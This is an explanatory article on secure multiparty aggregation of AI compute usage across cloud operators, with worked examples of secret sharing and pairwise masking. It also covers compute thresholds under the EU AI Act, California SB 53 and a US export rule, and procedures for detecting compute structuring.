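# Secure Multiparty Aggregation of Compute Usage Across Cloud and Data-Center Operators

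## One developer, several operators, one compute threshold

Secure multiparty aggregation of compute usage is a proposed method of enforcing laws on large AI models. It would let a regulator find out whether the total computing power a company has used across several suppliers exceeds a legal limit, while each supplier keeps its own figure secret. The method uses secure multiparty computation (MPC), a set of cryptographic techniques developed since the early 1980s that let parties who do not trust one another compute a function of their private inputs and reveal only the result. Here the inputs are the suppliers' usage figures, and the result is a yes or no.

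Regulators are interested in computing power, or compute, because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of it, and because outsiders can measure it without first knowing what a model can do. An operator is a company that runs data centers and supplies compute to customers or to itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. The developer is the company or person who uses that compute for AI work. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty applies, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or applying for a license.

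If a developer bought all its compute from one operator, that operator could total the developer's usage by itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) described a market in which some AI firms ran their own data centers or had an exclusive partnership with one large operator, but it already listed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as tied to both AWS and Google Cloud. Anthropic has since spread its purchases further. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, and the next month it committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft Azure, while Amazon remained its main supplier. Each of the three operators can see its own invoices to Anthropic but not those of the other two.

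Anthropic knows its own total, and a regulator could ask for it, which is roughly how the law works today. But as Heim and colleagues point out, regulators then depend on self-reporting by companies with growing incentives to obscure the answer. Operators are a second, fairly independent source, but each has only part of the data.

A developer may use several operators simply because it buys compute wherever there is capacity, or it may do so to stay below a compute threshold. Splitting or altering workloads so that each part stays below the threshold is called compute structuring, a term from banking, where a customer "structures" a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. A developer can split a training run without a fast connection between sites by training a model for some weeks at one operator, then copying the half-finished model to another and continuing there. Later stages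 of training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, are even easier to run at a different operator.

### The thresholds in force

Compute thresholds differ among the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and an export rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026.

| Rule | Compute threshold | What counts toward it | Who has to act |
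|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | All compute used to train one model | The developer |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model | The developer |
| BIS rule | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Chip performance provided to certain foreign companies, at one data center or across "linked data centers" | Whoever exports or transfers the chips, which can include the operator |

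The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once it passes 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires, among other things, that developers publish information about a new model's risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws count operations per model, regardless of how many operators supplied the compute. Splitting the work among operators therefore doesn't change a developer's legal duties, and it helps the developer evade them only if nobody notices.

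Much of the older literature refers to a third threshold, from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's threshold is also 10^26 operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule belongs to export control, the law on who may receive sensitive American technology. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) narrows this exception. It requires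 a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world when the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will provide significant computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country on a US list known as D:5, which includes China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is there. The rule also covers a data center that starts serving such a customer later, and one that already did so has 90 days to obtain a license. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

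"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that Heim and colleagues give as typical of a data center for advanced models. This threshold measures speed, whereas the European and Californian thresholds measure a running total of computation.

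The sum covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one commercial example that more or less does this, in which two data centers 83 kilometers apart are joined by optical fiber and appear to customers as one cluster. Two operators whose buildings have no such connection do not seem to fit Morrison Foerster's description, even if the same customer rents from both. On that reading, a Chinese developer could rent 8,000,000 TPP from each of two unconnected operators, 16,000,000 in all, without crossing the threshold at either.

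This would be at odds with the purpose of the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. The reading could change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster single out the mechanics of aggregation as something for companies to comment on. But a wider definition would be hard to apply, because the license requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and an operator that provides 8,000,000 TPP has no ordinary means of knowing about the other 8,000,000. The bureau does receive some monthly reports, which are a condition for sending advanced chips without a license to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to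 The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). The exemption covers only chips going to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, and according to Morrison Foerster the exporter has to report. That duty is tied to the export of hardware and does not produce a total of what one customer rents.

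Private aggregation therefore fits existing law only loosely. The AI Act and SB 53 count a model's total training compute but rely on the developer to disclose it. The BIS rule places duties on the supply side but, as described above, adds up compute only within a single network. A private total across unconnected operators would provide a check on what developers declare under the first two laws. It would be useful for the BIS rule mainly if BIS also counted compute across separate networks.

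### From record keeping to private aggregation

*Governing Through the Cloud* gives the fullest early statement of the idea that operators should help to enforce AI law. Heim and colleagues argued that operators could secure AI systems against theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify facts about customers and their work, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Their precedents were airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some, and banks, which keep records and look for illicit flows of money. Their proposal also covers companies that supply their own compute, because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by classing its usage as internal.

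The paper argues, in part, that operators already have the necessary information in their billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. According to the paper, an operator could probably use these to estimate how much compute a workload consumed and tell whether it was large-scale training or the everyday running of a finished model. Without access to the customer's code and data, the operator could not tell what data went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Private aggregation has the advantage of needing only the amount of compute and the type of workload, which are easier to determine. But these estimates are still uncertain. The paper assessed what was technically feasible, and an estimate that is good enough for billing may be too rough to settle a case close to the threshold.

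The problems that Heim and colleagues left open include making workload classification robust against customers who try to evade it and devising verification protocols that preserve privacy. Both bear directly on a developer with several suppliers. A developer can evade classification by splitting a job among operators, and no operator can detect this alone, however good its measurements, because nothing is wrong with its own part of the job. The operators have to combine what they know, but they are competitors, and a large shared customer's usage shows how much business a rival is doing and, over time, when the customer is training a new model. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking into ties between AI firms and operators when the paper appeared, so they would hardly welcome an open exchange of customer figures.

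Private aggregation is meant to produce the combined total without operators sharing their individual figures. A simpler alternative is for every operator to send its figures to the regulator in confidence and for an official to add them up. Any cryptographic scheme has to offer something this does not, and the case for one is strongest where operators or their governments are unwilling to let one official see everything.

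### Four operators and a trusted person

A small example shows what the protocols have to do. Operators A, B, C and D all supply the same developer. One unit is 10^24 operations, and the compute threshold is California's figure of 100 units (10^26 operations). The developer trains a model at A, continues at B, and does two later rounds of training at C and D.

| Operator | Units supplied |
|---|---|
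| A | 42 |
| B | 31 |
| C | 20 |
| D | 15 |
| Total | 108 |

The total is over the threshold, though even A supplied less than half of the permitted amount. The three largest operators, A, B and C, supplied 93 units between them, so any three operators who pooled their figures would conclude that the developer was within the limit, and only all four figures together show the excess. The European threshold is 10 units, and each of the four operators supplied more than that alone, so any of them that could tell what the compute was for would have enough information to report it. Private aggregation is worth the trouble only where the threshold is high compared with what a single operator is likely to supply.

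The protocols use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. In this example it wraps at 1,024, so only the remainder after dividing by 1,024 is kept, and 1,030 becomes 6. The true total, 108, is below 1,024, so wrapping does not change it.

Besides the operators and the developer, the other participant is the regulator, who wants the answer. Many protocols also use computing parties, which are servers that run the calculation and hold pieces of either the hidden figures or a decryption key. An operator, the regulator or an outside body such as a university could run one of these servers.

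Now suppose that all of them trusted one person completely. Each operator privately tells her its figure. She adds up 42, 31, 20 and 15, compares the sum with 100, tells the regulator only "above", and forgets what she heard. The regulator never learns that the total was 108, and the operators learn nothing about one another. Rival companies and several governments would not agree on such a person, so an MPC protocol replaces her with an exchange of messages among the parties themselves.

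Cryptographers define security by comparison with a trusted person. A protocol is secure if anything an attacker can learn or cause by taking part in it could also be learned or caused by dealing with the trusted person. To prove the part about learning, they construct a program called a simulator. It receives only the attacker's own figures and whatever answer the attacker is entitled to hear, which is all the attacker would have when dealing with the trusted person. It must then produce fake messages that the attacker cannot tell from those of a real run. Suppose the attacker is operator A. If a simulator that is not given D's 15 can produce everything A would see, then A cannot learn anything about the 15 from the real messages.

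This standard does not prevent output leakage, which is the information that the trusted person's answer itself reveals. Even with a perfect protocol, a regulator who already knew that A, B and C had supplied 93 units would infer from the answer "above" that D had supplied at least 8.

Proofs of security also depend on how badly the participants may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending different messages to different recipients or by stopping halfway. Colluding parties pool what they have seen or coordinate what they do, so a protocol that is safe against any one operator may fail against two or three together. A claim that a system is "secure" is of little use unless its designers specify which of these behaviors they allowed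 for and how many colluding parties.

Two of the three separate guarantees a regulator would want from such a system are that the answer follows correctly from the operators' figures and that those figures stay hidden. Either can hold without the other. Publishing the four operators' figures would give a correct sum with no privacy, while a protocol that returned a random word would keep the figures private but give a worthless answer. MPC can provide both guarantees, under stated assumptions about who misbehaves.

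The third promise is that the figures are true, which the trusted person can't guarantee. Suppose D privately tells her 5 when it supplied 15. She adds the figures correctly, gets 98, says "below" and keeps every secret. A protocol that imitates her perfectly will do the same, even if it is proven secure against malicious parties, because D could have chosen a false input in the ideal case too. Catching D requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as invoices, electricity records or an inspector's count of the chips.

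## What operators count and how the figures are combined

Operator A calculates its 42 units from an invoice for chips and hours, and perhaps from some measurements of how hard the chips worked. It has to convert these into operations and decide which of the customer's jobs to include. The other three operators have to do both in the same way, or the sum means little.

### From chip-hours to operations

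Heim and colleagues surveyed what operators record, partly by interviewing six of them. Every operator knows which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long, because it bills for them, and a customer can hardly falsify these billing records. Operators also monitor power consumption and the traffic between servers to keep their equipment healthy, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort these technical measurements by changing how a job runs, though this would probably slow the job down.

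The billing record is enough for a first estimate:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 1, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations at full speed and about 7.5 × 10^19 at 40% utilization.

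The same formula connects the two kinds of compute threshold, installed capacity (TPP) and accumulated operations. The table converts the American export rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into the number of operations that Nvidia H100s with that capacity would perform in a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one H100 | 15,800 TPP ÷ 16 bits | about 990 trillion operations per second |
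| Chips needed | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 | about 760 |
| Combined peak speed | 760 × 990 trillion | 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second |
| Speed at 40% utilization | 0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 operations per second |
| One year's work | 3 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds | about 9.5 × 10^24 operations |

That is 9.5 units in the running example, just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one. Operator A's 42 units would occupy about 3,400 H100s for a year.

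Operations can be summed across operators and over time, but capacity can be summed across operators only for a single moment. A developer that rents 8,000,000 TPP from operator A until June and another 8,000,000 from operator B starting in July never has 16,000,000 TPP at once.

The conversion depends on the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP stays the same because the shorter bit length cancels the higher speed. The operation count doubles, however, so the same 760 chips would pass the European threshold in a little over six months. An operator that cannot see the customer's code may not know which format a job uses. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they don't consider the details critical because the compute behind the largest models was growing about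 fourfold each year. That reasoning is sound for a legislator choosing a threshold, but less reassuring when a total of 108 is being compared with a threshold of 100.

Utilization is the least certain number in the formula. If all four operators assumed 40% and the chips really ran at 36%, the true total would be 97 and the answer "above" would be wrong. Assuming 100% would give a safe upper limit, but A's 42 units would become 105, which alone would put the developer over the threshold. Such estimates can be loose. Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, whereas the formula, with the 16-bit speed, gives about 38,000.

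Operators can replace some of the guesswork with measurement. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and an operator can also estimate the work done from memory traffic or power draw, although power does not rise in proportion to work. Not every operator collects all of these data. A common rule would have to specify whether operators submit measured figures or estimates from billing data, and what utilization they assume when they have no measurement.

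### Deciding which jobs belong together

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for choosing which jobs to add together. The procedure relies on the account of what operators can measure in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Tim Fist also co-wrote.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten operators can run the training of the most advanced models, and that these operators can record the necessary data without looking into the customer's work. Each operator uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify who is behind a job. The operators then report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of legal names. Seferis and Fist also assume that the developer is in a hurry. A training run typically takes about 100 days, and they take 18 months as the longest a developer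 would accept. They consider it safe enough if a developer can escape detection only by stretching its training over three years or more, since the field will have advanced by then.

The developer might run the parts of a job one after another, or run them in parallel and have them occasionally exchange updates. It might also disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

The operator first labels each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the operator accepts this. Otherwise it checks the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers against a cut-off for each. A job that reaches all three cut-offs is "training", one that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training". For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a cut-off of 10^24 where the law's threshold is 10^26, so that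 the pieces of a divided training run still count. They argue that customers cannot evade these labels by disguising a job, because disguise only adds activity. Fake internet traffic may make a training job look like a web service, but the job still needs all the computation that training requires.

These labels are very broad. One value over its cut-off is enough for a workload to count as "potentially training", so the label covers a job of a few hours on well-connected servers and the everyday running of a popular model. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather have some needless inspections than miss a training run.

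The operators or the central body then combine the labeled jobs of one customer. For every time interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last, the procedure adds up the operations of jobs that followed one another. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then it adds the sequences and parallel groups together. If any of these totals reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed reaches its cut-off, the customer is due for inspection. For the four operators, whose stages run one after another, the total is 42 + 31 + 20 + 15 = 108. As written, however, the procedure includes only running or scheduled jobs, so it would drop A's 42 units as soon as that stage ended. A working version would have to keep finished jobs on the list.

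If a sequence of jobs exceeds the speed cut-off, at least one job in it must also exceed the cut-off, because the average speed of a sequence can never be higher than that of its fastest job. The operator that ran that job can report it without data from the other operators. Seferis and Fist want the cut-off low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, that means roughly 10^18 operations per second or a little less, which is 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization. Even D, the smallest supplier in the example, would notice unless the developer spread the 15 units it ran there over more than five months.

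A single operator can detect the simplest form of compute structuring by looking at speed, which somewhat weakens the case for private aggregation. Heim and colleagues recommended recording speed as well as total operations for this purpose. But a speed test also flags every customer with a few thousand chips, and many of those customers will never come near 10^26 operations on one model. A combined total would distinguish customers who passed that threshold from those who only had the capacity to do so.

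For jobs that run side by side, the evidence is the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist would set the cut-off for this data by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates and lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) at two bytes each, one update is a terabyte. 100,000 updates are then 100,000 terabytes, and a cut-off at a thousandth of that is 100 terabytes. Researchers have reduced such traffic about 500-fold in experiments, which would leave 200 terabytes, still over the cut-off. But those experiments used models of at most a billion parameters, on four machines with eight H100s each.

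Seferis and Fist base all this on assumptions and did not run the procedure on any operator's records, so nobody knows how many evasive developers it would catch or how many innocent ones it would flag. They say it would fail if the parts of a model can train almost without communicating, for instance as separate "expert" networks that the developer merges at the end, because the data exchange disappears and the parallel jobs look unrelated. A hundred small parts would be harder to find than ten large ones. They also cite estimates that the number of operations needed for the same training result falls to about a third each year, so regulators would have to keep revising the thresholds. Stripping the safety training from a published model also takes too little compute to be detected.

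The assumption about the number of operators is also questionable. It may hold for complete training runs, but customers use structuring to avoid buying a complete run from any one operator. A piece of 10^24 operations takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, and far more than ten companies can rent out that many. Seferis and Fist consider the precise number of operators unimportant, but it matters for a private protocol, which doesn't count compute supplied by operators outside it.

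### What operators can add and what they have to compare

In Seferis and Fist's design, the recipient of the reports sees how much compute each operator supplied to each identifier, but not customers' names. Private aggregation would compute the same result without disclosing those figures, though it suits some parts of the procedure much better than others.

| Part of the procedure | What it needs | Private computation |
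|---|---|---|
| Labeling a job | One operator's own records | None; each operator does it alone |
| Total operations | One figure from each operator | Addition, then a comparison with the threshold |
| Combined speed of parallel jobs | One figure from each operator | Addition, then a comparison with the cut-off |
| Whether jobs overlapped in time | Start and end times from two operators | Comparison of records |
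| Whether parallel jobs exchanged data | Traffic records from two operators | Comparison of records |

Traffic is the hardest figure to combine. Operator A can see that a job sends data to an internet address, but only operator B knows that the same developer rents the server at that address. If the developer passes the data through storage at another company, neither A nor B sees the other's address, and they would have to look for transfers of similar size at similar times. Four operators make six pairs, each perhaps with dozens of jobs to compare. Secure multiparty computation can in principle make these comparisons, but they take far more work than adding four numbers.

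A regulator could avoid most of the comparisons by having operators add up everything that might be training, whether or not the jobs seem connected. As Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total is an upper limit for any single job within it. If the total is below the threshold, no combination of the counted jobs can be above it, so the regulator can leave that developer alone and request records only from developers whose totals are above it. Only the longest permitted time interval needs checking, because usage is never negative and so that interval always has the largest total. The disadvantage is more false alarms, since a developer with three unrelated models of 40 units each would have a total of 120.

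Seferis and Fist note that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world. An operator acting alone can therefore mark a job as suspicious, without any comparison, if the job makes large, regular external transfers but otherwise looks like training.

### Accounting rules

The four figures are ambiguous until the operators agree on accounting rules. The most important rule concerns inference, the running of a finished model. A developer with many millions of users could pass 10^26 operations through inference alone, so the answer would always be "above" and the regulator would learn nothing from it about training. Leaving inference out requires finer labels than Seferis and Fist's. According to Heim and colleagues, large training runs stand out by their steady load on tens of thousands of chips, their regular traffic between servers and their limited contact with the internet.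 In one study they cite, software recognized AI jobs of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

Laws and proposals also differ on which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. California includes later fine-tuning. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act also includes the generation of synthetic training data, which would look like inference to an operator. In the running example, the work at C and D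 is later rounds of training. Without it, the total is 73 and the developer is below the threshold.

The choice of time window can also change the answer. Suppose the developer finished its work at A and B in December and moved to C and D in January. Counting by calendar year would give 73 units in one year and 35 in the next. A rolling window, with each count covering the previous 18 months, would give all 108. Eighteen months would match Seferis and Fist's assumption about how long developers are willing to wait. But neither the European nor the Californian threshold has a time limit, so a developer that spread its work over a long enough period could stay below 100 units in every window and still be subject to the legal duties.

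Operators will also want a reporting floor, a level below which they need not report, to avoid work on small customers. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US licensing scheme for AI chips issued in January 2025 and since rescinded by the Commerce Department, contained both a floor and a calendar-year count. According to an analysis on the legal website JD Supra, one of its exceptions required advance notice of shipments of 3,200,000 aggregate TPP or more, about 200 H100s, and a further notice when a recipient reached its maximum for the calendar year. When counting operations, the effect of a floor depends heavily on what it applies to. A floor of one unit per job would let a developer run any number of 0.9-unit jobs unreported, whereas a floor of one unit per customer at each operator would keep a customer's unreported total across four operators below four units.

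Operators also lease chips from one another, which can make the total too high or too low. Suppose that 12 of D's 15 units ran on chips that D had leased from A. If A traces its chips to the final user and also reports those 12 units, they are counted twice and the total rises to 120. If A instead treats D as its customer while D reports only the chips it owns, the total omits the 12 units and falls to 96, which is below the threshold.

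The same difficulty arises in export law. In guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and others may control access or use the computing power. It told the owner of the chips to apply for authorization and counted each chip against only one quota. The Bureau says the rule of November 2026 covers both direct and indirect access, so a customer stays within its scope even through a chain of leases.

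For operations, ownership is probably the wrong basis, because the owner of leased chips may not know who is using them. It would be better for the operator that contracts with the developer to report all the usage it sells, including usage on leased chips, and for the operator that leased out the chips to report nothing for that developer. In the example, D would report 15 and A would report 42. Both companies have a record of the lease, so an auditor could check for omissions and double counting.

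Operators don't invoice themselves for their own use, so a count based on invoices alone would miss it. If operator A were itself the developer in the running example, its 42 units would be internal use, and the count would include only the 66 units it bought from B, C and D. A company that trains models in its own data centers therefore has to take the number of chips and hours from the systems that assign work to its servers. Heim and colleagues expect every operator to have these records, since nobody can run a large cluster without tracking the state of its machines. A rule would also have to treat each corporate group as a single operator, or an operator could move its AI work into a subsidiary. American export regulations provide a precedent for one class of approved data-center companies. The version displayed in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules,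 counted a company's chips together with those of all its parents and subsidiaries.

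## Adding figures with secret shares and cancelling masks

In the simplest case, the regulator names a developer and asks every operator how much compute it has supplied to that developer, as counted under the accounting rules. Each operator enters one number, which is 0 if it has never dealt with the developer. The protocol hides a 0 like any other figure, so nobody learns which operators are suppliers.

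Cryptographers have two standard ways of adding such numbers without revealing them. In additive secret sharing, each operator splits its figure into random pieces and gives each piece to a different computing party. In pairwise masking, each operator masks its figure by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

### Secret shares

Suppose there are three computing parties. Operator A draws two random numbers between 0 and 1,023, say 617 and 288. It then picks a third so that all three add up to 42 when the arithmetic wraps around at 1,024. The third number is 161, because 617 + 288 + 161 = 1,066, and 1,066 − 1,024 = 42. A sends each computing party one of the three numbers over an encrypted connection, and the other operators do the same with their figures.

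| Operator | Figure | Piece for party 1 | Piece for party 2 | Piece for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 617 | 288 | 161 |
| B | 31 | 94 | 850 | 111 |
| C | 20 | 733 | 512 | 823 |
| D | 15 | 405 | 76 | 558 |
| Sum modulo 1,024 | 108 | 825 | 702 | 629 |

Each party adds up its own column and announces the result. The three partial sums add up to 2,156, and subtracting 1,024 twice leaves 108. The method works because adding the twelve pieces by operator gives the same total as adding them by computing party.

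If parties 1 and 2 pool their pieces from A, they have 617 and 288, which are random numbers that A drew independently of its figure. Parties 2 and 3 have 288 and 161. The 161 depends on A's figure, but A also subtracted the random number 617 to get it. That number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,023, so the result was too. Any two pieces are therefore uniformly random, and for each of the 1,024 figures A might have had, exactly one value of the missing piece fits. Two parties learn nothing about A's figure from their pieces, however much computing power they have.

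The wrapping is essential for this. *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?*, a guide from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains secret sharing with an organization that splits its spending of £10,000 into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000. If pieces are never negative and nothing wraps around, whoever receives the £3,000 knows that the organization spent at least that much. The guide warns that its example is simplified.

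In practice the arithmetic would wrap at about 2^64, which is far above any possible total, so the operators could count in units much smaller than 10^24 operations. Wrapping also makes negative entries possible. If D entered 1,019 instead of 15, the entry would count as −5 and the total would fall to 88, so the operators may have to prove that their entries lie within a permitted range.

Additive sharing requires every computing party to complete its computation. If party 3 goes offline, the other two partial sums are not enough to recover the total. Shamir's secret sharing tolerates missing parties because it splits a number into n pieces, any t of which can restore it, while t − 1 or fewer reveal nothing about it.

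For three pieces of which any two suffice, each operator picks a random straight line whose height at position 0 is its figure. It gives the three computing parties the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic here wraps at 1,031 instead of 1,024, because restoring the number can involve division and this works reliably only if the modulus is prime. (Modulo 1,024, half of 216 could be 108 or 620, since doubling either gives 216.)

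| Operator | Line | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 + 300x | 342 | 642 | 942 |
| B | 31 + 517x | 548 | 34 | 551 |
| C | 20 + 95x | 115 | 210 | 305 |
| D | 15 + 641x | 656 | 266 | 907 |
| Sum modulo 1,031 | 108 + 522x | 630 | 121 | 643 |

The sum of the four lines is also a line, and its height at 0 is the total. Two points determine a line, so any two computing parties can find the total. If party 3 is missing, the height at 0 is twice party 1's sum minus party 2's, or 1,260 − 121 = 1,139, which wraps to 108. A single piece reveals nothing about A's figure, because for every figure A might have had, exactly one line passes through both that figure at 0 and the piece. To require more than two pieces, the operators use curves of higher degree.

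Tolerating absences makes collusion easier, because any two of the three parties could now reconstruct A's 42 from the pieces A sent them. Additive sharing requires all three pieces.

### Masks that cancel

Pairwise masking needs only one central server, which can be the regulator's own. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published the best-known version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They wanted to train a model on data from many phones (federated learning), for instance to predict the next word in a text message, without the server seeing any single phone's contribution.

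Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, the pairwise mask. One of the two adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it. If the operators are in a fixed order, *x*ᵢ is operator *i*'s figure and *s*ᵢⱼ is the mask that operators *i* and *j* share, then operator *i* sends

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + (sum of *s*ᵢⱼ over all later operators *j*) − (sum of *s*ⱼᵢ over all earlier operators *j*), modulo 1,024

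Four operators form six pairs. Suppose the masks are 500 for A and B, 213 for A and C, 371 for A and D, 96 for B and C, 640 for B and D, and 777 for C and D.

| Operator | Figure | Pairwise masks | Masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | + 500 + 213 + 371 | 102 |
| B | 31 | − 500 + 96 + 640 | 267 |
| C | 20 | − 213 − 96 + 777 | 488 |
| D | 15 | − 371 − 640 − 777 | 275 |
| Sum modulo 1,024 | 108 | 0 | 108 |

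The regulator receives only the last column. Its four values sum to 1,132, which wraps to the true total, 108, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Apart from that sum, the values are uniformly random. This method still shows the regulator the exact total. With secret sharing, the computing parties can instead keep the total in shares and compare it with the compute threshold in that form.

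Two operators can use Diffie-Hellman key agreement to agree on a mask even if the regulator carries all their messages. In an example with tiny numbers, everyone knows the base 2 and the modulus 23. A picks the secret exponent 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. B picks 7, computes 2⁷ = 128, and publishes 13, the remainder after dividing by 23. A then raises B's 13 to the power 3, B raises A's 8 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 12. Someone who sees only the 8 and the 13 would have to work out one of the exponents. That is easy here but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for an ordinary computer when the numbers have hundreds of digits. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the two participants turn the shared result into a seed for a random-number generator, which produces as many masks as they need.

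The operators need new masks for every count. If A reused its masks the following month and its figure had risen from 42 to 47, it would send 107 instead of 102, and the regulator would see the increase of 5.

If D goes offline after agreeing on its masks, the other three values add up to 857. Their true sum is 93, and the extra 764 is what remains of the three masks shared with D. The regulator needs those masks to remove the 764. A, B and C could reveal them, but one of the three might go offline first and leave its own masks uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every participant split its secret key by Shamir's method at the start and give the pieces to the others. As long as enough participants remain, the server can restore D's key and recompute D's masks.

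This creates a new danger, because D may only have been slow. If its 275 arrives after the regulator has restored the masks, the regulator can add 764 to get 1,039 and recover D's figure of 15.

The remedy is double masking. Each operator also adds a private mask known to nobody else, and it distributes Shamir pieces of the seed for this mask too. Suppose the private masks are 310, 55, 902 and 450, so that A, B, C and D send 412, 322, 366 and 725. For each operator, the others then release only one kind of piece:

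- If the operator's value arrived in time, they release pieces of its private seed.
- If it did not, they release pieces of its secret key.

Without D, the values from A, B and C add up to 1,100, which wraps to 76. The regulator subtracts their private masks and the 764 that D's value would have cancelled, and gets 93. If D's 725 arrives late, adding 764 gives 1,489, which wraps to 465. This is D's figure of 15 plus D's private mask, which the regulator cannot restore.

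A dishonest regulator might tell some operators that D had dropped out and others that it had not, to collect both kinds of piece. In the stronger version of the protocol, participants sign the list of those still present, and each checks that enough others have signed the same list before releasing any pieces.

### Ten companies in place of millions of phones

Most of these mechanisms exist because phones get switched off or lose their connection, and cannot easily contact or identify one another. Their contributions are also long. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that their protocol needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the data openly when each of roughly a thousand users contributed a vector of about a million numbers.

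Each operator sends one number. The operators know one another, have permanent connections, and could be under a legal duty to take part. Instead of using Diffie-Hellman, they could give one another lists of random numbers directly. Bonawitz and colleagues decided against that because the exchange would be enormous with long vectors and many users, but ten operators form only 45 pairs. Masks exchanged this way would keep the figures secret even from someone with a large quantum computer, which could break Diffie-Hellman.

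Much of the later research makes the method faster for very large groups, which matters little for a group of ten. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, let each participant share masks with a few neighbors instead of with everyone. According to Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, the server's work then grows with N log N instead of N², where N is the number of participants. Their own protocol returns to secret sharing, with a small committee of participants adding up the pieces. They report that it is 4.6 times as fast as the previous best method for 100,000 participants.

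Li, Lin and colleagues designed a system called LERNA for a fixed group that adds up figures repeatedly. Members set up their shared secrets once and safely reuse that setup, which saves one round of messages each time. This would suit a group of operators that reported every month.

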